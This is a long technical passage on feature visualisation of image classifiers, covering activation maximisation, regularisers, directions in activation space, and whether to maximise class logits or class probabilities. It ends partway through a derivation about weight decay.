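# Visualising combinations of neurons: joint objectives, directions in activation space and class logits

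## Neurons, activation vectors and images made by optimisation

Feature visualisation is a way of studying an artificial neural network by making inputs for it. A researcher picks a quantity inside the network, and a program adjusts an image until that quantity is high. The resulting image is a clue to what that part of the network detects. The quantity can be the output of a single neuron. It can also involve many neurons, such as a sum of several outputs, a weighted combination of a whole layer, or the score that a classifier gives to a class such as "cat".

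### A small image classifier

An image classifier takes in a picture and outputs one score per class. Oakland University's teaching page *CNN Architecture Explorer* describes a small classifier that sorts colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, which include cats, dogs, ships and trucks. The network receives each picture as 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel.

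A neuron is a unit that computes one number, its activation. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and usually passes the total through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. Training sets the weights and biases.

The classifier's early layers are convolutional. A neuron in such a layer receives only a small patch of the image. Many neurons share one set of weights, called a filter, and each applies it to a different patch. The neurons that share a filter make up a channel. The first layer here has 32 filters, each with 27 weights (3 × 3 pixels in three colours) and a bias. It applies each filter at 32 × 32 positions, which gives 32 channels of 1,024 neurons. Some writers use "neuron" more loosely. *CNN Explainer* (Wang,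 Turko and colleagues, 2020), for example, calls a whole channel with its map of outputs one neuron.

Pooling layers in between shrink these maps. Max pooling, the usual kind, keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block. The last maps form 128 channels on a 4 × 4 grid, and the classifier feeds those 2,048 numbers to its last hidden layer, which has 256 neurons.

An activation vector consists of the activations of all channels at one position. It has 128 entries on the 4 × 4 grid and 256 in the last hidden layer, which has no positions. Each activation vector is a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron and contains every combination of activations that the layer could have.

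The output layer turns the 256 activations into ten logits, one score per class, which may be positive or negative. A final function, the softmax, converts the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the cat logit is 4, the dog logit is 2 and the other eight logits are 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and eight ones, about 70 in total, so the cat gets 78%, the dog 11% and every other class a little over 1%.

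### The optimisation loop

During training the images stay fixed and the weights change. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image:

1. Fill an image x with random noise.
2. Run the network on it and read off the objective f(x), the quantity to raise.
3. Compute the gradient of f with respect to the pixels: for each of the 3,072 values, how fast f would rise if that value went up slightly. Backpropagation, the same algorithm that training uses, delivers all of these in one pass.
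4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image, x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η is the learning rate.
5. Return to step 2.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, repeat the cycle 1,000 times for each image.

For a neuron in the first layer, the optimised patch comes to look like the neuron's filter, w. While the neuron is above zero, its activation is w·x + b, where x is now its patch of the image, so the gradient with respect to the patch is w and every step adds a small multiple of the filter. The patch's contrast also grows without limit, because more contrast always means more activation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), who introduced the technique and its name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, rescaled the image to a fixed norm after every step. For neurons in deeper layers, the gradient changes as the image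 changes, and different starting noise can lead to different local maxima.

### Why the plain loop produces noise

On its own, the optimisation loop rarely produces a recognisable picture from a large classifier. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got images full of high-frequency patterns, in which values change sharply from one pixel to the next. The network responded strongly to these images, but they looked like nonsense to a person. Tuning the learning rate carefully did not remove the noise. After a long run, the images also tended to show some of what the neuron detects in real photographs, but the noise dominated. Olah and his colleagues linked the patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

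The layers that shrink the image are part of the cause. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example in which a 2 × 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a 16 × 16 image two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. If the objective is the sum of all the outputs, the derivative for each pixel is that weight, so the gradient is +1 for 192 pixels and −1 for the other 64, which form a regular grid. Each step of gradient ascent strengthens this grid in the image, whatever the image shows. Max pooling has a similar effect because the gradient flows back only to the largest number in each block.

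In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced these patterns through ResNet50, a widely used classifier. The high-frequency content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step between blocks of layers. It behaved quite differently with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over a block. An untrained ResNet50 showed much the same jumps as the trained one, so the architecture alone can produce the pattern in the gradient.

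That is probably not the whole explanation. According to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), the noise is rarer in networks trained against adversarial examples, and these can have the same strides and pooling layers as other networks. It looks as if the architecture favours certain patterns and training affects how strongly the network responds to them.

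### Keeping the image readable

The most direct remedy is a penalty. The objective becomes f(x) − λ·R(x), in the notation of *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022), where the regulariser R is large for images with some unwanted property and λ sets its weight. One common choice of R, total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Blurring the image at every step does much the same. Both methods also suppress edges, which are high-frequency too and which the network may really be detecting. (A learned image prior, a model of what photographs look like, gives more realistic pictures but makes it harder to tell what came from the network.)

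Random transformations suppress the noise more selectively. Before each step, the program shifts, scales and rotates the image slightly, at random. In the 16 × 16 example, a random shift changes which weight applies to each pixel. Over many steps, all four weights apply to every pixel equally often, so the average gradient is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 everywhere and the grid cancels out. A pattern that still raises the objective when shifted by a pixel or two keeps growing.

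With Fourier parameterisation, the program adjusts the strengths of waves instead of pixel values. Any image is a sum of such waves, from broad swells of light and dark to pixel-sized ripples. The effect on the optimisation comes from how the waves are scaled. Let the strength of wave k in the image be s_k·z_k, where z_k is the adjustable number and s_k is a fixed scale, large for broad waves and small for fine ones, as in real photographs. The derivative with respect to z_k contains one factor of s_k, and converting back to an image adds another, so each round changes the wave's strength by η·s_k²·g_k, where g_k is the derivative with respect to the strength itself. If s_k is inversely proportional to frequency, a wave ten times finer grows a hundred times more slowly under plain gradient ascent for the same g_k.

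The change of coordinates does not move the maxima of the objective, and fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps adding it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the change only speeds up the climb or also leads it to different maxima. Even with no other restraint, it seemed to reduce the noise.

Colours need separate treatment, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. The 2017 authors measured these correlations in the training images and used them to derive a 3 × 3 matrix that turns three uncorrelated numbers into a colour. The program adjusts these three numbers.

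Their network was GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a classifier with training on the ImageNet photo collection. Unless they noted otherwise, they ran 2,560 steps in the Fourier and colour coordinates, at a learning rate of 0.05, with Adam, a variant of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each number separately. At every step they

- padded the image by 16 pixels,
- shifted it by up to 16 pixels,
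- scaled it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05,
- rotated it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5,
- shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and
- cropped off the padding.

It is less clear how well this carries over to newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* describes earlier methods as struggling with networks more recent than VGG, a 2014 design, and failing on ResNets. But when Zhu and Cangelosi combined Fourier coordinates with random transformations on a ResNet, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, they saw red and black spots for the ladybird class on all four, though the transformer's images were more diffuse. They judged the images by eye, so some of the disagreement may be about what counts as readable.

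### Neurons, sums and logits as directions

Nothing in the loop requires f to be the output of one neuron. Let a be a layer's activation vector and v a list of weights of the same length, and take as objective

f = v·a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a weighted combination of this kind a direction, since v is an arrow in activation space. A single neuron is the direction with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, so it points along one of the axes. The sum of two neurons has a 1 in two places. In a convolutional layer, the program can apply v at one position or add up the results over all positions. Adding over all positions with a single 1 in v gives the channel objective that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used for most of their images. Some joint objectives cannot be expressed as a fixed list of weights. DeepDream, for instance, raises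 the sum of the squares of all activations in a layer.

A class logit does fit. For each class c the output layer of the small classifier has 256 weights w_c and a bias b_c, and it computes

z_c = w_c·h + b_c

where h is the activation vector of the last hidden layer. No ReLU follows. The bias is the same for every image, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Maximising the cat logit is therefore the same computation, step for step, as maximising the direction w_cat in the last hidden layer. Where a weight in w_cat is negative, the objective goes up when that neuron goes down, so the finished image reflects what the "cat" score counts against as well as what it counts in favour.

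The identity holds only for the last hidden layer. The logit is not a weighted sum of an earlier layer's activations, because ReLUs lie in between. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) scaled up a classifier's hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar without changing their direction, and the predicted class changed to "cheetah". In a purely linear network, the same scaling would not have changed the predicted class.

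### Why look beyond single neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they detect more than one thing. This limits what we can learn from a catalogue of single-neuron images. Unit 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues ruled out a subtle trait shared by cats and cars, since the optimised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things. Black and colleagues show another neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal condition to the definition, requiring that interventions on the neuron's activation also influence the network's behaviour for both concepts.

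A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, along directions that are not at right angles. Olah and colleagues found an apparent example in InceptionV1. The layer mixed4c has a neuron for cars, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no neuron for cars alone, and the car signal spreads over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still separate the two as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

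In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect by training a tiny network to compress five features into a layer only two numbers wide. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. This arrangement makes the features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so when only one feature is active, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31 instead of 0. Readings along the other two directions give −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still listed superposition among the field's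 hypotheses.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two features and two neurons. At first, each feature has its own neuron. Rotating the two feature directions by 45° puts them along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and the layer has lost no information. An image that maximises the second neuron would have to contain both features. An image that maximises the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs only the first feature, though in a trained network someone has to find that direction first.

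## Choosing between the class logit and the class probability

The output layer's weights already supply the direction for a class, so to see what the network detects for "cat", we only have to choose between maximising the cat logit and maximising the cat probability. The two rise and fall together for most photographs, but maximising one can produce quite different images from maximising the other.

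### The first class visualisations for ImageNet

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximisation to a classifier with 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training photographs from ImageNet. Their objective was

z_c(x) − λ‖x‖²

where the regulariser ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values (an L2 penalty). They started from an image of zeros and added the average training photograph to the result, so a zero meant "same as the average photograph". The gradient of the penalty is −2λx. At a learning rate η, each step therefore multiplies the image by 1 − 2ηλ and adds η∇z_c, which keeps the contrast from growing without limit.

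The pictures were recognisable, and a single picture often showed several aspects of a class. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They also tried the probability, and reported in one sentence that the results were "not visually prominent".

A class's logit and its probability can move in opposite directions. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 67%. If a change to the image moves the logits to 1, −3 and −4, the first class's probability rises to 98% even though its logit has halved. If the logits instead become 4, 5 and 0, the first class's logit doubles but its probability drops to 27%, and the network assigns the image to the second class. So an image can have a high cat logit without the network classifying it as a cat.

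### The gradients

It is easiest to begin with the logarithm of the probability. Taking the log of the softmax gives

log p_c = z_c − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The last term is known as the LogSumExp of the logits, and it behaves like a smooth version of their maximum. Its derivative with respect to any logit z_k is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is just p_k. Hence

∇log p_c = (1 − p_c)∇z_c − Σ_{k≠c} p_k∇z_k

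The chain rule then gives the gradient of the probability itself:

∇p_c = p_c · ∇log p_c

The gradient of the logit is ∇z_c, which involves no other class. The gradient of the log probability multiplies ∇z_c by 1 − p_c and the gradient of each other logit z_j by −p_j. These coefficients sum to zero because 1 − p_c is the total probability of the other classes, so the objective puts as much weight in total on lowering the other logits as on raising the chosen one. De Brébisson and Vincent (2016), in *The Z-loss*, describe this as competition between the outputs.

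For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The gradients for the first class are

∇log p₁ = 0.335∇z₁ − 0.245∇z₂ − 0.090∇z₃

∇p₁ = 0.223∇z₁ − 0.163∇z₂ − 0.060∇z₃

The table gives the coefficient on the class's own logit gradient, ∇z_c, in this case and in two extreme ones.

| Situation | p_c | Logit | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 2, 1, 0; first class | 0.665 | 1 | 0.335 | 0.223 |
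| 1,000 classes with equal logits | 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.000999 |
| Logits 10, 1, 0; first class | 0.99983 | 1 | 0.00017 | 0.00017 |

The second row is roughly where an optimisation starts, since random noise does not look much like any class. Here the log probability is close to the logit as an objective. The gradient of the log probability is 0.999 times the difference between ∇z_c and the average gradient of the other 999 logits. The gradient of the raw probability points the same way but is a thousand times smaller, so plain gradient ascent on it barely changes the input.

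In the third row the network is already almost certain, so the log probability is close to its maximum and its gradient almost vanishes too. The logit's gradient does not shrink. If we instead maximise the third class, whose probability in the same row is 0.000045, the log probability has a gradient of almost exactly ∇z₃ − ∇z₁, while the raw probability again has almost none. The gradient of the probability therefore vanishes when the probability is near 0 or 1, that of the log probability vanishes only near 1, and that of the logit vanishes in neither case.

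### Why do probability images look worse?

One explanation in the literature, raised as a concern by Simonyan and colleagues, is that the optimisation may work mostly by suppressing other classes. The other is that optimising through the softmax is difficult.

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) suggests that earlier results from maximising the class probability may have been poor because of the factor p_c, which shrinks the gradient to nothing when the class is improbable, rather than because of the other logits. If this is right, the log probability should work well, since its gradient lacks that factor. It did work well in the paper's experiments, but those used a learned image prior, which changes the situation, as discussed below.

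*Feature Visualization* reports a test without such a prior. After finding that logits gave better-looking images than probabilities, its authors tried the log probability (the LogSumExp form), which did not seem any better than the raw probability. On the face of it, this counts against the vanishing gradient as the cause of the difference.

We should be cautious about how much the test could have shown, because ∇p_c is ∇log p_c times a positive number, so the two gradients point in the same direction on any given image. With small enough steps and no penalty, plain gradient ascent passes through the same series of images for both objectives, at different speeds. Adam, the authors' default optimiser, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which also removes most of the difference in speed. If they used Adam here, we should expect the two objectives to give similar images whatever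 the reason for the poor quality. In that case, though, a tiny initial gradient cannot have been the main problem, because Adam would have compensated for it.

A similar effect appears in heatmaps. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a class score to highlight the regions of a photograph that count towards that class. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, compared heatmaps from the probability and the log probability. In their example the two were barely distinguishable for Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at a single image, but they differed for a variant that adds up gradients from a series of images. We would expect this from the factor p_c, which rescales the whole map at one image but gives some images more weight than others when there are several.

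There is also direct evidence that the softmax need not stop the climb. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* is a study of images that are meaningless to people but that classifiers label with confidence. In it, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports gradient ascent on the softmax probability that reached 99.99%, with images that were mostly unrecognisable. Adding a regulariser made them more recognisable and the confidence slightly lower. The optimisation had clearly succeeded on its own terms. (This does not show that the logit would have done better, since plain ascent on a logit tends to produce noise as well.)

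The 99.99% figure suggests a problem that belongs partly to both explanations. At that probability, the coefficient on the class's own logit is 0.0001, so making the image more typical of the class barely increases the objective. An L2 penalty makes this worse. The probability cannot exceed 1, so once it is close to 1, the penalty outweighs it and shrinks the image until the probability starts to fall. A logit has no such ceiling, so more evidence for the class keeps increasing the objective. The faint image produced by maximising the probability would fit the phrase "not visually prominent", though Simonyan and colleagues did not say what their probability images looked like.

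The vanishing gradient at the start of optimisation looks like the weaker explanation, at least for modern optimisers. The suppression of rival classes and saturation near a probability of 1 are harder to separate, because both come from the same LogSumExp term.

### What a strong image prior changes

According to *Feature Visualization*, a strong generative model fixes the problem whatever its cause, and the probability then becomes a principled thing to optimise. The principle is Bayes' rule. Let p(x) be how likely an image x is as a photograph, and p(c | x) the classifier's probability for class c. Then

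log p(x | c) = log p(x) + log p(c | x) − log p(c)

The last term does not depend on the image, so raising the sum of the first two leads to images that are likely among photographs of the class. The rule uses the log probability rather than the logit, and *Plug & Play Generative Networks* describes the logit as "not quite the right term" in this setting.

Nguyen, Clune and their co-authors turned the sum into an update with three parts. The first moves the image towards looking more like a photograph of any kind, the second raises the log probability of the class, and the third adds a little random noise for variety. They found that setting the size of each part separately worked better. Setting the first and third to zero gives activation maximisation without a prior. Making the first part pull pixel values towards zero gives an L2 penalty, which is in effect a very crude model of photographs.

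Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, use the same sum, called classifier guidance. At every noise level, they add the gradient of a classifier's log probability, multiplied by a guidance strength, to their own gradient (*Generative Models*, 2026). At strength zero, the class label has no effect. Guidance makes the images look better but noticeably less varied.

Without the prior, the easiest way to suppress every other class may be to produce a pattern that would never appear in a photograph. The prior penalises such patterns heavily, which steers the optimisation towards realistic images. Most realistic images that rule out all other classes are good pictures of the target class.

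Even so, the log probability is not always the best choice in practice. In *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed a simplified case in which each class is Gaussian. To illustrate in one dimension, suppose two equally common classes have means of −1 and +1, each with a variance of 1. The probability of the right-hand class is then 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)), which keeps rising as x moves past +1 into regions with almost no data, even though the density of that class peaks at +1. A perfect prior would pull x back, but real priors and classifiers are approximations.

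Ma and colleagues treated the logit as a stand-in for the log density of image and class together, and gave it more influence by weakening the rival term:

z_c − log Σ_j exp(τz_j)

With τ = 1 this is the log probability. The FID measures how far a set of generated images is from real photographs, so lower is better. On ImageNet it fell from 6.20 at τ = 1 to 5.27 at τ = 0.5, and was 5.30 at τ = 0.3. In an example with a dog, the ordinary gradient faded during the last 50 of 250 steps, while the gradient with τ = 0.5 traced the dog's outline more and more clearly.

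This is equally consistent with the suppression of rivals and with saturation, because the change weakens the rivals' influence and removes the stall at the same time. The coefficient on the class's own logit is now 1 − τq_c, where q_c is the softmax of the scaled logits. For τ = 0.5, it stays at or above 0.5 however certain the classifier is.

*Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023), which studies how much a classifier reveals about its training data, also supports using the logit. Even with a generative adversarial network as the prior, a logit objective produced images closer to a class's real photographs than the log probability did. Nguyen and colleagues argued that telling a class apart from others is a different goal from resembling it. However, the comparison is not purely between the logit and the log probability,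 because they also added a penalty that kept the activations of the last hidden layer near a reference point. Without such a penalty, the logit can grow simply because all the activations do.

### Two classes that look alike

The difference between the objectives is clearest when two classes share most of their appearance. Since 1 − p_c is the sum of the rivals' probabilities, we can rewrite the gradient of the log probability as

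∇log p_c = Σ_{k≠c} p_k(∇z_c − ∇z_k)

This is an average of differences, weighted by the probability of each rival class. Anything in the image that raises z_c and z_k equally contributes nothing to the term for class k.

Take a toy classifier with the classes African elephant, Indian elephant and teapot. Let s be the amount of general elephant in the image (trunk, grey skin) and e the size of the ears, with logits

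z_African = 3s + e, z_Indian = 3s − e, z_teapot = 0

Increasing s always raises the African elephant's logit three times as much as increasing e by the same amount. Maximising the logit therefore produces an image with a lot of trunk and somewhat larger ears.

For the log probability, the balance depends on the current values of s and e. At s = 0 and e = 0, all three classes have a probability of one third, and the derivatives for s and e are both 1. A trunk helps here because it rules out the teapot. At s = 2 and e = 0, the two elephants have almost 50% each and the teapot has 0.1%. The derivative for e is still 1, but the derivative for s has fallen to 0.004, because more trunk would raise both elephant logits equally and the teapot is already almost ruled out.

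The log probability stops adding to the trunk but does not remove it, although a penalty on the image could then weaken the trunk until the teapot becomes a serious rival again. In a network with 1,000 classes, the early steps do reward shared features, because nearly all of the probability lies with classes that are not elephants. The effects of shared features cancel only once the similar class holds most of the probability outside the target class.

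The same thing happens in heatmaps. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that a Grad-CAM map for the class probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's logit map and each rival's. If the chosen class's logit map also highlights a region that belongs to a rival, the subtraction can remove that region.

One suggestive observation about optimised images comes from Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016). In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, they made images for the logits of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, using a generator network as the prior. The images for many pairs of classes looked very similar, such as hartebeest and impala, or baboon and macaque. To find out whether the method was at fault, they compared the images with the training photographs that gave the highest logits. The photographs of the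 paired classes looked similar too. Some pairs differed visibly in both the real and the synthetic images. For example, bullfrogs often had darker, rougher skin than tree frogs. Indian and African elephants were almost impossible to tell apart in either.

They then optimised the softmax probability instead and got distinctive patterns for the two elephants, as the algebra predicts. But they called the result preliminary, did not publish the images and left interpreting them to future work. We do not know whether the patterns showed ears or some incidental difference between the two sets of training photographs that a zoologist would not think of.

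If only one rival class matters, it is simpler to maximise a difference of logits, z_African − z_Indian. In the toy example this equals 2e. The shared features cancel from the first step, and the gradient does not fade as the network becomes certain. In the last hidden layer the difference is again a single direction, w_African − w_Indian. The drawback is that the objective does not reward the features that both elephants share, so without a prior the image may contain ear-like shapes and little else.

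A more flexible version subtracts the logit of whichever rival class currently has the highest. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) describes this as a remedy for the vanishing gradients of the log probability, and extends it from the strongest rival to the k strongest. The aim is an image that is representative of the class and distinct from several similar classes.

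### Which one to use

Recent class visualisations mostly use the logit. Zhu and Cangelosi used it for all four of their networks and gave the same reason as Simonyan and colleagues had twelve years earlier. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) also found that raw logits gave the most recognisable images of tissue under the microscope.

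*Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) starts from a random input, raises a class's logit for a fixed number of steps and uses the final value, rather than the image, to estimate how well a model has learned the class. A model that has seen very few examples should not be able to reach a high value. A probability would probably be of little use here, because an optimiser can easily push it to 99.99% with a meaningless image.

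There is also a good case for using the probability. Lerma and Lucas point out that the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax. For a correctly labelled example, the loss is −log p_c, so the gradient of p_c captures the whole effect of an input on the loss, which the gradient of one logit does not. They generally favour the probability for heatmaps, except in methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. An input that raises all logits equally does not affect the classification, but it can greatly affect a single logit and a picture made from it.

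The measure used to compare the logit with the probability can decide which does better. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examines a method that explains classifications by contrast with other classes, and remarks that when the score is the class probability, it seems obvious that backpropagating from the probability will beat backpropagating from the logit. Judging by how recognisable the images are may well favour the logit, since people recognise an elephant by its trunk.

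The class logit is suited to showing what a class looks like to the network, including what it shares with other classes, but the network may assign the resulting image to another class, so this needs checking. A difference of logits is better for showing what sets the class apart from one known rival, and the log probability is better if the network's own probabilities should determine which rivals count. The log probability is also the natural choice for drawing realistic examples of a class with a strong image prior, though weakening its rival term may improve them. The raw probability is a poor objective because its gradient points in the same direction as that of the log probability but nearly vanishes at the start of optimisation.

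## What a class logit leaves undetermined

A term added equally to every class logit changes neither the classification nor the usual training loss, but its effect can still appear in every class visualisation.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Let g(x) be any function that takes an image and returns a number. If we add it to every logit of a finished classifier, the probability of class c becomes

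exp(z_c + g) / Σ_j exp(z_j + g) = exp(g)·exp(z_c) / (exp(g)·Σ_j exp(z_j)) = p_c

Adding the same function g of the image to every logit doesn't change the predictions or the training loss, because the factor exp(g) cancels in the softmax. But it does change the gradient of the logit, from ∇z_c to ∇z_c + ∇g.

For example, a classifier for cats and dogs might measure the amount of whiskers w and the amount of stripes t in an image. Its logits are w for cat and −w for dog. The altered version adds g = 5t to both logits.

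| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog logits at w = 1, t = 1 | 1 and −1 | 6 and 4 |
| Cat probability | 88% | 88% |
| Gradient of the cat logit, for (w, t) | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
| Gradient of the dog logit | (−1, 0) | (−1, 5) |
| Gradient of the log cat probability | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) |

With a limit on total contrast, the image for the original cat logit contains only whiskers, while the image for the altered cat logit contains five times as much stripe as whisker. The image for the altered dog logit is also mostly stripes. Stripes have no influence on the network's decisions, but someone who saw only the images for the altered logits might conclude that it recognises both animals by their stripes.

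Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. They mainly criticised saliency maps, which shade each pixel of a photograph by the gradient of a logit. They concluded that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

The network can produce such a shift without extra parts. Adding one vector u to the output weights of every class shifts every logit by g = u·h, where h is the activation vector of the last hidden layer. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) point out in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* that the predictions cannot identify this shared component. So w_cat + u is as good a "cat direction" as w_cat. Since u can be any vector, any direction in the last hidden layer could be the cat direction, provided the other classes' weights change by the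 same vector. Only the differences between classes' weights, such as w_cat − w_dog, are fixed.

### Reading logits as log densities

If the shared part is arbitrary, it is puzzling that logit images resemble their classes as often as they do. Srinivas and Fleuret looked for an explanation in an idea from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. It treats the logits as a model of images and classes together:

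p(x, c) = exp(z_c(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the total probability one. Calculating it for real images would take far too much computation, but it drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on x. Dividing p(x, c) by its sum over all classes gives the ordinary softmax, so this reading is consistent with everything the classifier does.

If all classes are equally common, log p(x | c) equals z_c(x) plus a constant. Maximising a logit then leads to a mode of the model, an image that is more probable for the class than any similar image. Srinivas and Fleuret call this the implicit density model. (Ma and colleagues relied on the same reading in their work on diffusion models.)

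We can also split the logit into two parts:

z_c(x) = log p(c | x) + log p(x) + log Z

The first term is the classifier's decision. The second is how probable the image is under the model, whatever its class, and equals the LogSumExp of the logits minus log Z. Adding g to the logits changes only the second term. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore argue that class visualisations depict the implicit density model and may be of limited use for explaining how the network tells classes apart. This seems right as a warning, though the first term still contributes to the gradient, so a logit image does contain evidence that the classifier uses. However, we cannot tell which parts of the image are that evidence just by looking at it.

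It is also unclear whether an ordinary classifier has learned a sensible p(x), because its loss is the same for every g. Grathwohl and colleagues had to train p(x) separately, by raising the LogSumExp on real images and lowering it on images generated from the model. Their network produced recognisable samples of the CIFAR-10 classes and classified 92.9% of test images correctly, against 95.8% for a standard network of similar design. The blog post *Classifiers as generators* argues that ordinary training is enough, but it shows only one image from one network, a somewhat recognisable handwritten zero made by maximising the logit plus the LogSumExp.

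### The score-matching experiments

Srinivas and Fleuret tested whether a better implicit density model gives better gradients. They used score matching, which trains the gradient of a log density to agree with that of the real data. At first sight this requires knowing the real density, but integration by parts removes it:

E[½‖∇z_c − ∇log p_data‖²] = E[tr(∇²z_c) + ½‖∇z_c‖²] + constant

The averages are over training images. The trace term sums the second derivatives of the logit, and it is small when adding noise to a photograph tends to lower the logit. It was estimated from the average change in the logit when a little random noise was added.

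They trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One was a standard network, one had score matching added to its loss, one had a term with the opposite effect ("anti-score-matching"), and one had a penalty on the size of the logit's gradient. They made class images by gradient ascent on the logits, starting from random inputs, and evaluated them with a separately trained classifier.

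| Network | Accuracy on test photographs | Optimised images assigned to the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Image quality did not follow classifier accuracy. The anti-score-matched network was more accurate than the score-matched one, yet its images were far worse. In a search over settings for score matching, networks with accuracies between 71% and 77% had image scores from 41% to 86%. The standard network also gave higher densities to noisy photographs than to clean ones, which fits the noise that plain activation maximisation tends to produce.

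None of the images looked realistic, however, and the best score went to the gradient penalty, which does not explicitly fit a density. Srinivas and Fleuret found this result surprising and left it unexplained. The experiment shows that training choices with little effect on accuracy can have a large effect on the images. But the extra loss terms changed the whole network, including the differences between logits, so the experiment does not show that the shared part of the logits caused the changes in the images.

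*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) later moved away from the density explanation, proposing that gradients look meaningful when a network is relatively insensitive to changes that make an image unrealistic. It also proved that the gradients of an ideal classifier are confined to the parts of the image that carry information about the class, such as the bird rather than the background. This supports interpreting the gradients of class probabilities, which g does not affect, but the theorem does not extend to a single logit.

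### What training does to the shared part

The loss permits any g, but that does not mean training produces one. For a training image, let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − y_k, and z_k = w_k·h + b_k, so

∂L/∂w_k = (p_k − y_k)h

Adding this up over the classes gives

Σ_k ∂L/∂w_k = (Σ_k p_k − Σ_k y_k)h = (1 − 1)h = 0

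For example, if the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the three gradients are −0.3h, 0.2h and 0.1h, which sum to zero. Plain gradient descent subtracts the same multiple of each gradient from its weight vector, so the individual vectors change but their sum does not. The same is true with momentum, which averages past gradients. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) gives this derivation for language models, where each class is a possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

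Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also shrinks the sum. If S is the sum of the weight vectors, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, each step gives

S ← (1 − ηλ)S

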